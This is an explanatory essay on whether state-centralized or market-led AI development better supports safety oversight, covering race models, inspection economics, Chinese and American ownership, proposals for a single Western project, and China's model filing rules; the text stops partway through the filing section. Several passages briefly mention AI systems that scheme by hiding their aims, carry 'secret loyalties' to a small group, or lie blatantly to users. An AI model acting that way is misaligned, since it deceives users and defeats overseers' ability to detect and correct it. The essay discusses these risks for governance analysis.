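# Whether Centralized or Market-Led AI Development Better Supports Safety Oversight

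## What "centralized" and "market-led" mean, and what oversight has to do

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems now in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the leaders in China. Their most advanced systems, known as frontier models, can write software and carry out research, and the same abilities could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Safety oversight is the ability of someone other than the developer to learn of such a danger, judge it and have it corrected. People disagree about whether oversight is easier when a state directs AI development or when companies compete.

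The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) explains their reasoning and rejects most of it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power a city or destroy one. They also worry that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. Khanna replies that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders. Khanna concedes that state-owned laboratories might produce safer AI, but thinks it would very likely be slower and less capable too.

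Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that each major information technology brings demands for central management, and that AI is the latest example. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) comes down weakly against merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) into one project. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but it would also remove the rivals who have the skill and motive to expose malpractice. The paper calls the overall balance "very unclear" and argues that the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between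 the two.

### Ownership, number, goals and the power to stop

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "centralized". It can mean that the state owns the developer, that there is only one developer, that the state sets the developer's goals, or that the state can stop the developer's work. A country can have any of these without the others. For example, a defense contractor has private owners but builds what a ministry orders. A government can also hold shares in a company and let the managers decide its plans.

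Forethought's question is about the number of AI developers, which its researchers warn against confusing with the degree of government involvement. Contracts and public-private partnerships can involve the state deeply in AI development while several developers remain. One of the researchers' suggestions would centralize only the power to stop training. Companies would continue to compete, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

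Writers on regulation often use "centralized" in another sense. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) uses "centralization" to describe whether rules and enforcement come from one high-level authority, and treats private leadership versus shared control as a separate dimension. In this sense the European Union is centralized, because its AI Act sets one body of rules for every member state and creates an AI Office, even though the EU does not build the models it regulates. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) describes China as "centralized on safety but decentralized on innovation", which would be contradictory if the word had only one meaning.

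Three narrower terms avoid most of the ambiguity. Centralized development takes place in one or a few projects that a government owns or commands. In state-directed development, companies build the systems, but the state largely determines their goals, their resources or whether they can launch. In market-led development, competing private companies choose their own goals and timing.

### Who builds and who checks

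None of those terms specifies who checks the work, so the grid below shows combinations of builders and checkers. Companies build all the leading frontier models, so the examples of state builders come from nuclear weapons programs.

| Who builds | Who checks | Example | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The companies themselves, under public promises | The safety commitments that American AI companies made to the White House in 2023 | The company |
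| Private companies | A regulator under binding law | The EU AI Act | The company, or the regulator within its legal powers |
| Private companies | A state agency that controls launch | China's filing procedure for public generative AI services | The company, or the agency before launch |
| The state | The same part of the state | Early US nuclear weapons work | The builder |
| The state | A body outside the builder | The same work after 1988, when Congress created a separate safety board | The builder, under outside scrutiny |

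The arrangements for private developers differ mainly in what happens when a company doesn't comply. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment, which no law obliges it to keep, risks its reputation, while one that violates the EU AI Act risks a fine. In China, a developer that does not pass the filing process cannot lawfully open its service to the public.

The nuclear examples also come closer to isolating the effect of checking than any comparison of the United States with China, because the country, technology and owner stayed the same while the checker changed. They show that a state builder can have an independent checker, meaning a tester or regulator whose budget, staff and career prospects do not depend on the builder's success. Independence is separate from the power to stop the builder, since the 1988 board could recommend changes but could not order a shutdown.

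### China: competing companies under state direction

China fits the label "centralized" poorly, though it is the usual example, because founders control several of its AI companies. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model unsettled the industry in 2025, was funded entirely by its founder's hedge fund until 2026. When it took outside investment that June, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan and kept control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The data firm WireScreen (2026) put Liang's stake in DeepSeek at 81.6 percent in August. It put the founder's stake in the Beijing company of Moonshot, a rival start-up, at 51.8 percent. The founder of MiniMax, a listed competitor, owns under a quarter of the shares but controls the company through weighted votes.

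These companies are real competitors, though their ownership overlaps. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen groups as China's "AI tigers", and Alibaba has invested in three of them. Both also sell their own frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used government registry records to reach a similar conclusion, that private companies rather than the state drive development.

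State money is still present, often through several layers of ownership. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's second round. According to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the vehicle for that round holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and the state-owned carrier China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the round. China Mobile's indirect stake is therefore a little over 1 percent of the company. Even if Liang, the founder, bought no new shares, he would still hold about two thirds of DeepSeek after the dilution.

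*How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) gives a much larger figure: state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. This measures money promised across the whole market, not shares in AI developers, but it suggests that a young company looking for funds will have trouble avoiding state money. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* describes the government as investor, regulator and customer at once, and finds that it does not act as a controlling shareholder.

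The Party and state have other channels of influence over AI companies. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes industry alliances that a government sponsor typically sets up, helps finance and supervises to unite private companies around the Communist Party's objectives. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) notes that Chinese leaders have invited AI founders to high-level Party meetings. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the filing systems, decides which public-facing models may launch.

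Some observers see more central control. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralized planning apparatus, and points to a Beijing institute founded in 2020 with city and ministry backing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China's release of freely downloadable models is a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The committee was arguing for American countermeasures, so its account of Chinese motives calls for some care. Both claims concern goals and resources, and both could be true while founders keep their voting power and companies compete for customers. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism", which seems about right. In the terms above, it is state-directed development.

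### The United States: a market with the state moving in

American developers are closer to the market-led type. They have private investors, and they decide what to train and largely when to release it. But a June 2026 executive order provides for the federal government to identify "covered frontier models", those it judges to have advanced cyber capabilities, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models.

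The US government has also become a shareholder in private companies. *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) covers interests in dozens of firms, many of them bought with money that Congress had set aside for semiconductors. The Department of War became the largest shareholder of the rare-earth miner MP Materials by buying $400 million of preferred stock. The administration justifies such deals on grounds of national security and competition in fields including AI.

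In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI developers and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported no such talks at Anthropic. The OpenAI stake was only under discussion, but at 5 percent it would be several times larger, as a share of the company, than China Mobile's indirect holding in DeepSeek. That would not mean Washington directs OpenAI more than Beijing directs DeepSeek, so the size of a government's stake is a poor measure of its control.

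### What oversight has to do

Oversight has four functions, and a country can be good at one and bad at another.

The first task is getting information to regulators. This works well if regulators learn of a dangerous ability before the public encounters it, if companies must also report on models they use only internally, and if the regulator's own staff can test what developers tell them. The volume of reporting is a poor measure of this, because a long file on a model's political opinions contains nothing about whether the model can help build a weapon.

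Capacity to pause is the legal power and practical ability to stop a training run, a release or a running service. The Stimson Center warns that large language models are hard to turn off in an emergency. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. A strong capacity to pause therefore works early and fast. It also meets the harder test of working against a developer that the government wants to succeed.

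Whistleblowing matters because employees often see a problem before inspectors do. A good system gives them a way to report outside the developer, protects them from dismissal and gagging clauses, and covers dangers even when no law has been broken. Someone must then investigate what they report. On government projects, secrecy rules can also make it a crime to report a problem.

Public transparency means that people outside both company and government can see test results, failures and incidents in enough detail for independent researchers to check them. Informing the regulator does not guarantee this, because the regulator may not publish what it learns. The public then cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

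Schiff observes that monitoring rarely works without incentives or penalties, and a badly designed oversight regime can slow innovation without providing the intended protection.

Two old problems of regulation affect all four functions. One is information asymmetry, where one side knows much more than the other. Schiff lists what AI companies know and governments mostly do not: trade secrets, the sources of training data, the design of the models, and what is feasible inside the organization. A developer also knows which tests it ran and chose not to mention. Public ownership does not solve this, because a minister still depends on the project's managers to report what went wrong. Competition offers a partial remedy, since rivals have the expertise to examine one another's systems, while a state with strong powers can demand the documents.

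The other problem is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to restrain. Even without bribery, an agency that relies on the industry for expertise, and whose staff hope to work there later, may come to see risks as the industry does. A government's own interests can also compromise its oversight. If it owns part of a developer, a pause costs it money, which is why the talks about a government stake in OpenAI raised questions of regulatory conflict. A pause can also embarrass a government that has staked national prestige on its companies. China's government controls whether AI products can launch, but it also badly wanted its companies to launch them. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Carnegie Endowment notes, China put economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility first so that its companies could catch up.

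### Why the comparison is hard

Very few countries have frontier AI developers, and those countries differ in many ways besides how centralized their AI development is. China and the United States have different courts, newspapers and ruling parties, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If Chinese regulators learn more about a model before launch, or Chinese employees report fewer problems, state direction is only one of several possible causes. The European Union has a third system of rules but few leading developers on which to test it.

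Safety outcomes are even harder to observe. AI has no long accident record like aviation's, and a year without a catastrophe may reflect good oversight or luck. Companies often don't disclose smaller incidents. Counts of the incidents that do become public can mislead, because a country that makes reporting easy will record more of them and look more dangerous than a country that hides them. Most of the available evidence on AI therefore concerns intermediate steps, such as what a regulator received, whether a release was stopped, or what happened to an employee who complained. Nuclear power and other older industries have decades of recorded outcomes, but the comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be downloaded.

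## Theory: races, inspection and the case for a single project

Much of the argument over centralized development rests on theory because frontier AI has such a short record. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Several later papers extend or dispute this model.

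### The race model

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

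Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap of Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival gets s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

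The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Here e is the rival's enmity. How much the leader would mind losing doesn't affect its choice, because it wins either way.

To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, and the risk of disaster falls as µ rises. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these risks:

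| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams never reduce the risk when teams know either no one's capability, including their own, or everyone's. They sometimes do when each team knows only its own. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others. In most cases, though, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward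 speed.

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to cut safety almost to zero. This finding concerns information that passes between competitors. Safety oversight also depends on disclosure, but a confidential report to a regulator need not reach rivals. In a later two-firm model, which the same paper summarizes, Fudenberg and Koh found instead that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) addresses a similar concern and assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay.

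### What a merger does in the model

Modeling the case for a single Western project requires at least three teams, because a foreign competitor remains after the Western teams merge. The example below extends the two-team calculation to three teams. It also lets enmity differ between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues mention only as a possible refinement.

The leader has a capability of 0.9, a domestic rival 0.8 and a foreign rival 0.75, and both rivals have an enmity of 0.5. The leader must deter both, so its safety is the lower of the two limits they impose. The domestic rival's limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the foreign rival's is 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3. If the two domestic teams merge and keep the leader's capability, only the foreign limit remains, and safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

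| Situation | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 0.20 | 80% |
| Domestic teams merge, foreign enmity stays at 0.5 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Domestic teams merge, foreign enmity rises to 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

The merger helps only while the foreign team's enmity stays below 0.75. Even if enmity remains at 0.5, the benefit disappears if the merger prompts the foreign team to raise its capability from 0.75 to 0.8. But pooled talent and computing power might raise the merged team's capability to 0.95, and its safety would then be 0.2 even against a fully hostile rival. Whether merging improves safety in the model therefore depends on the teams' enmity and capabilities, which nobody has measured for the United States and China.

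The case for a single project depends most on the assumption that a lone project wants safety. In the model, a team with no rival chooses s = 1 because it loses nothing by waiting and gains nothing from a disaster. A real project is under pressure to hurry from a limited budget, a director who wants results, and perhaps a president facing an election. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, disregard for harm to others, and the contest itself. A merger would end the contest between the merging teams, but it wouldn't make impatient leaders patient. It also wouldn't correct a team's honest overestimate of its own safety, an error that can't occur in the model because every team knows its true s.

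The original model also assumes that the higher score always wins, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the frontrunner only a probability of winning, which shrinks toward one half as the technology becomes more uncertain. That paper assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a racing country, far above the 0.2 in the example, so neither number should be read as a forecast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two identical players, but acknowledges that private developers and smaller states may also take part. Their omission is a serious limitation here, because a model with one player per country cannot be used to compare one American project with several.

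### Regulation instead of merger, and when inspection works

All the teams would be better off if they all became safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model and shows that a team's average payoff rises in proportion to average safety. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the payoff is three quarters of the safety level. But a team that slows down alone risks losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which two players each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk from unsafe play is below about 52 percent, both play unsafe, and above about 92 percent, both play safe. Between those values, either pattern persists once established, so an outside intervention that moved both players to safe play could have a lasting effect.

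A regulator could supply that push without a merger. Suppose, in the three-team example, that the law requires both domestic companies to keep safety at 0.3 or higher. The domestic rival can no longer undercut the leader, the foreign rival still has no reason to overtake, and safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, as it did with the merger. A stricter minimum would let the foreign team win. It might then win more safely, because a slower domestic leader leaves it more room to take precautions. With a domestic minimum of 0.6, the foreign team's safety would be about 0.45, but that would do little to reassure a government that fears losing the race.

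Regulation works only if companies obey it. In a simple inspection model, a developer gains g by breaking a rule, an inspector catches the violation with probability p, and the penalty is F. The developer complies when p × F is greater than g. If skipping some tests would earn a company $100 million and inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must exceed $400 million. A $500 million fine is enough, since its expected cost is $125 million.

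Racing raises g. If getting to market first were worth $50 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion with the same inspectors, and few companies could pay that. Competition can therefore make fines ineffective even if they would work well in a less competitive industry.

Fines have a different weakness against a state developer. The money moves from one public account to another, and the treasury may replace it. Suppose the project's managers treat a $500 million fine as if it cost them $50 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, they would see an expected penalty of $12.5 million. They earn no profit from an early launch, but if they valued the credit for it at $40 million, they would still break the rule. Inspectors would have to catch more than 80 percent of violations to deter them. These numbers are invented, and data on how regulators treat publicly owned operators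 are a better guide to the size of the effect. A fine on a public body may still deter violations if the legislature refuses to replace the money and the director loses staff.

Penalties other than fines are more likely to work in both systems. A public manager can lose a job as easily as a private one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, which would hurt any developer that needs them. Belfield also describes ways to raise the chance of detection. For example, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a large data center, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an unreported training run. The same techniques could be used on a state project, but the government would have to cut off chips to a project whose model it wants.

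### Whether one project would race less

In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar consider these questions in a political setting rather than in a model. They doubt that a merger would much reduce racing between Western developers, partly because teams inside a project can race one another and partly because regulation could restrain separate companies.

Competition can also reward safety. Companies may publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customer demand has worked poorly as an incentive so far. In the comments on the analysis, one reader pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. The reply accepted this point but expressed doubt that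 an ordinary government-led project would do much better.

Racing also reduces the time available for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with a toy model by Carlsmith, in which developers can deploy AI safely only while their "safety range" stays ahead of their "capability frontier". A race advances the frontier faster, which leaves researchers less time at each level of capability, and it draws people and computing power away from safety work. A single project that kept the same deadline would have the same problem.

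A central project's effect on China could matter more than all its domestic effects. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause near the end. But China might respond by concentrating its own resources, and a central project might lose time to bureaucracy. Forethought's paper argues that competition with China would probably intensify, as in the third row of the example above. One reply is that China might respond differently if a government merged its developers with the open aim of making AI safe than if the aim was to beat China. The paper considers the second aim much more likely, and a good deal of American rhetoric supports that view.

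### Security and the number of chances to fail

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security. One commenter gave an example in which a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from one central project, but a 33 percent chance against each of three separate projects because the effort is spread thinner. The chance of at least one theft from the three is then about 70 percent. This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, which is doubtful when companies use the same software and suppliers, and that every stolen model is equally valuable.

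Davidson and Hadshar reply that the goal is adequate security, which several projects might reach with government help. They expect the US government could protect between two and five projects at the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, and perhaps at the fifth. That would take a large improvement, since Belfield noted in 2024 that no company yet met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A central project could also grow so large that it became harder to protect. For example, three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300 people who might leak, while a national effort might hire 1,000.

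Projects can also fail in ways other than theft. In the race model, only one team builds the AI, but in reality several could, one after another. A commenter compared each new system to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If every project has a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI, independently of the others, the chance of at least one dangerous AI is 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three and 26 percent with six. On this view, the number of developers has to fall, because slowing each one down is not enough.

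The same arithmetic can favor more projects. Suppose each project has an independent 40 percent chance of discovering how to make advanced AI reliably safe. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. A successful developer could publish the method, or show by example that safe development is commercially possible, which would leave other companies without an excuse for developing AI unsafely.

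Which calculation matters depends on whether one failure would do more harm than one success would do good. The commenter who proposed the urn thinks that attack is easier than defense, and that a safe AI built three months earlier would therefore offer little protection against a dangerous one. The reply was that one good project probably outweighs one bad one at present capability levels, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons beyond human ability. The commenter also doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. According to a later message in the exchange, two projects are better than either one or six. That answer seems more useful than a choice between one and many, though nobody has evidence for the exact number.

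### The ability to stop, and who could use it

Perhaps the best argument for a single project is that it could stop to investigate warning signs. If its researchers saw early signs of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its developers, they could study the problem before training a larger model. A private company that stopped would have to worry about its domestic competitors. Outside regulators could order all the companies to stop together, but they would need enough expertise to recognize the warning signs, and most experts might prefer to work for the developers.

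This argument shows that a lone project would lose less by stopping, but its leaders would still have to want to stop. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead, because its supporters would have justified it as a race. Another commenter predicted that the current American president would appoint a leader with no interest in the dangers. Several companies with different leaders are at least unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

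Some people favor centralization because they expect it to slow AI development. One commenter argued that a central project would greatly delay AI and cited nuclear fusion as a precedent, saying that fusion research lost momentum when one group won most of the government money for a single large reactor design. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics in any case. The Manhattan Project suggests the opposite effect, since it gathered people and money for work that had hardly begun. Centralization can evidently slow a technology or speed it up, so people who favor it as a way to slow AI need to explain why it would have that effect.

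Forethought's researchers argue against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. They worry especially about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve a small group of people. If the project had no rivals, fewer outside experts could find such a tendency, and the project would have no commercial reason to share its best systems. The researchers suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, after which private companies would adapt and sell the models. But they have found no convincing way to stop a project from ignoring such limits once it had become very powerful. A government can repeal its own policy, so these limits are less dependable than the checks that competing companies place on one another in order to survive.

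### Seven safety features for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks what would make a government project less dangerous if one existed. It takes no position on whether the United States should centralize development. The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the researcher prepares topics but lets the conversation wander. Such interviews are good for collecting safeguards that a single author might overlook, but they can't show that a safeguard works. The paper also doesn't report how many experts supported each of its recommendations.

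The first of the seven features is a system for getting bad news to leadership. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a listed ability appeared. An emergency channel would be modeled on CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president and, in its first year, cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Employees could also file a formal dissent and stay anonymous by having someone else argue it.

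The second feature is a set of pause rules. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a designated contact, with a justification to follow within about an hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the president could also order a halt. The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a model and before using it internally. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe.

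A board of civilian technical experts would judge those arguments, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. This third feature goes further than the board Congress created for nuclear weapons sites in 1988, which is only advisory. But Hastings-Woodhouse would use the same appointment rules: the president nominates the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. A president who wanted the project to move quickly would therefore help choose the people who could stop it.

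The fourth feature is two separate internal teams, one to audit whether the safety procedures work and one to estimate the probability of catastrophe before each checkpoint. The fifth is an office to follow foreign progress and plan for crises. It would be kept apart from the builders so that the builders could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. The sixth is a national laboratory that would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The last is a plan for AI systems that do AI research, which would limit how much they may speed up the work so that human reviewers can keep pace.

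Most of these features would be just as useful at a private company. The narrower advantage that Hastings-Woodhouse claims for a central project is that it could set one threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful domestic competitor would benefit. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. But Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that fear of a foreign adversary could tempt a government project to accept inconclusive tests. When the paper was published, researchers did not know how to write a convincing safety case for far more advanced systems, so a project that obeyed the rules would probably have to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse openly accepts this, but a government that had founded the project in order to win might not.

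### An allied public-private project

Belfield proposes a joint project intended to weaken the link between centralized development and national rivalry. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models together. They would begin with a pilot, expand if it went well, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually negotiate with adversaries. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for several governments that paid different shares and received different access. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

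Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first on security, and private companies rank first on feasibility because they already exist. Private and national projects tie when their ranks are added up. The rankings are one researcher's judgments, and Belfield offers them as a contribution to a debate that needs more work.

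A joint project with allies could have a longer lead and less reason to rush, because allies supply things the United States needs, including Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. Its members would expect evidence before they paid, which would force managers to write down risks that those running a secret national project could keep to themselves. An adversary might also fear a surprise attack less if several governments had to know about it beforehand. In the race model, a joint project would widen the gap and lower the foreign rival's enmity.

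Both effects are uncertain. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the others, so an ally's real power would be to complain or leave. Leaving is a weak threat for a country that depends on American military protection. China might also see an alliance of all its technological rivals as more threatening than a single American laboratory. The plan also assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous, visible computing clusters. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found cheaper methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

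### The nationalization debate of 2026

The public argument over state ownership in 2026 has been less careful about these distinctions. Ackerman, writing in October, bases his argument on distrust of the owners. He criticizes a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He also complains that outsiders cannot see inside the laboratories to tell whether predictions of catastrophe are sincere or a way to attract investors.

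That complaint is a strong argument for disclosure. It supports nationalization only if a government laboratory would be more open, and secrecy rules make that doubtful. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project's funding was hidden from the vice president and Congress. A law could require private companies to publish their test results without any state ownership.

Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute appeared in June, so he was responding to earlier proposals, not Ackerman's. Most of the essay concerns innovation and free speech, but part of it bears directly on oversight. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. Kahn later ran the board that set American airline routes and fares, found it thoroughly captured by the industry,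 and helped abolish it.

The airlines in that story were private, though, so Kahn's experience shows that a regulator can become too close to private companies, which is also a danger under market-led development. Thierer's recent examples support his argument better. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with the same power over an AI developer could keep a dangerous but popular product running, or use safety as a pretext to control a model's output. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so even his approach allows for outside oversight.

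Several proposals fall between these two. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of the large AI companies. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, agrees that concentrated power is the most urgent danger from AI but rejects this remedy. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that the former White House adviser David Sacks also warned against nationalization while President Trump was himself considering public stakes.

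In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research operations into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. They argue that both companies began with promises to put safety first, but market pressure drew them away from those promises. In their view, public laboratories would have no investors to impress and could avoid duplicate training runs.

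The essay relies on Congress to provide "more rigorous oversight" than venture capitalists have. The history of American weapons programs suggests that lawmakers do not always meet even that low standard. Schneier and Sanders also put Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind the leading companies. If they are right, an American national laboratory would start with a close foreign rival, the situation in which the race model predicts the least safety.

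## China's filing records: what developers must tell the regulator

In the inspection model above, even a large fine fails if inspectors rarely catch violations. China reduces that problem for public chatbots by requiring developers to describe their models to the CAC, the country's internet regulator, hand over safety test results and let officials try the product before launch. More than 1,200 services had completed this process by the end of October 2026. The main legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other national agencies issued in July 2023.

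Officials therefore learn about a public chatbot before its launch and can delay it. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what they look for and which models they see.

### Three procedures

Algorithm filing began in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, under rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose posts in a social media feed. A company had ten working days after launch to report its algorithm, so filing gave officials information but no control over the launch. The 2023 measures required generative AI providers to follow the same procedure.

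In practice, officials built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the first. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains how the two fit together. It draws on official documents, Chinese legal analysis and interviews from April to June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. One lawyer explained the gap between the written rules and what officials did: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

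The stricter procedure is the generative AI service filing, in which officials test the model itself. Applications that only call a model that has already passed can use a lighter procedure called registration.

| Procedure | Who needs it | What officials examine | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services whose algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people | A description of the algorithm, its data sources and a self-assessment | The CAC's national online system |
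| Generative AI service filing | Companies that offer the public a model they trained, modified or run themselves | Training data, safety test results and the working product | A provincial CAC office, then the national CAC |
| Application registration | Applications that call a filed model without changing it | The application and its own controls | A local CAC office |

Whether a company must file or register depends on who controls the model. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes another developer's model or runs an open-source model on its own servers. If it only writes prompts for a filed model, it can usually complete the lighter registration instead. An application that calls an unfiled foreign model usually doesn't qualify for registration. Sabio wrote the guide in August 2026 for AppInChina, which sells help with these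 procedures, so it is a good source on the paperwork but a less impartial one on how much help a company needs.

Many public services must complete both the algorithm filing and one of the other two, which is why Chinese lawyers speak of a dual system.

### One chatbot's route to launch

A Beijing start-up that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public would typically begin with the algorithm filing. The company enters its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and uploads a security self-assessment. It also lists each training data set and its source, and declares whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise regarded this stage as largely a formality.

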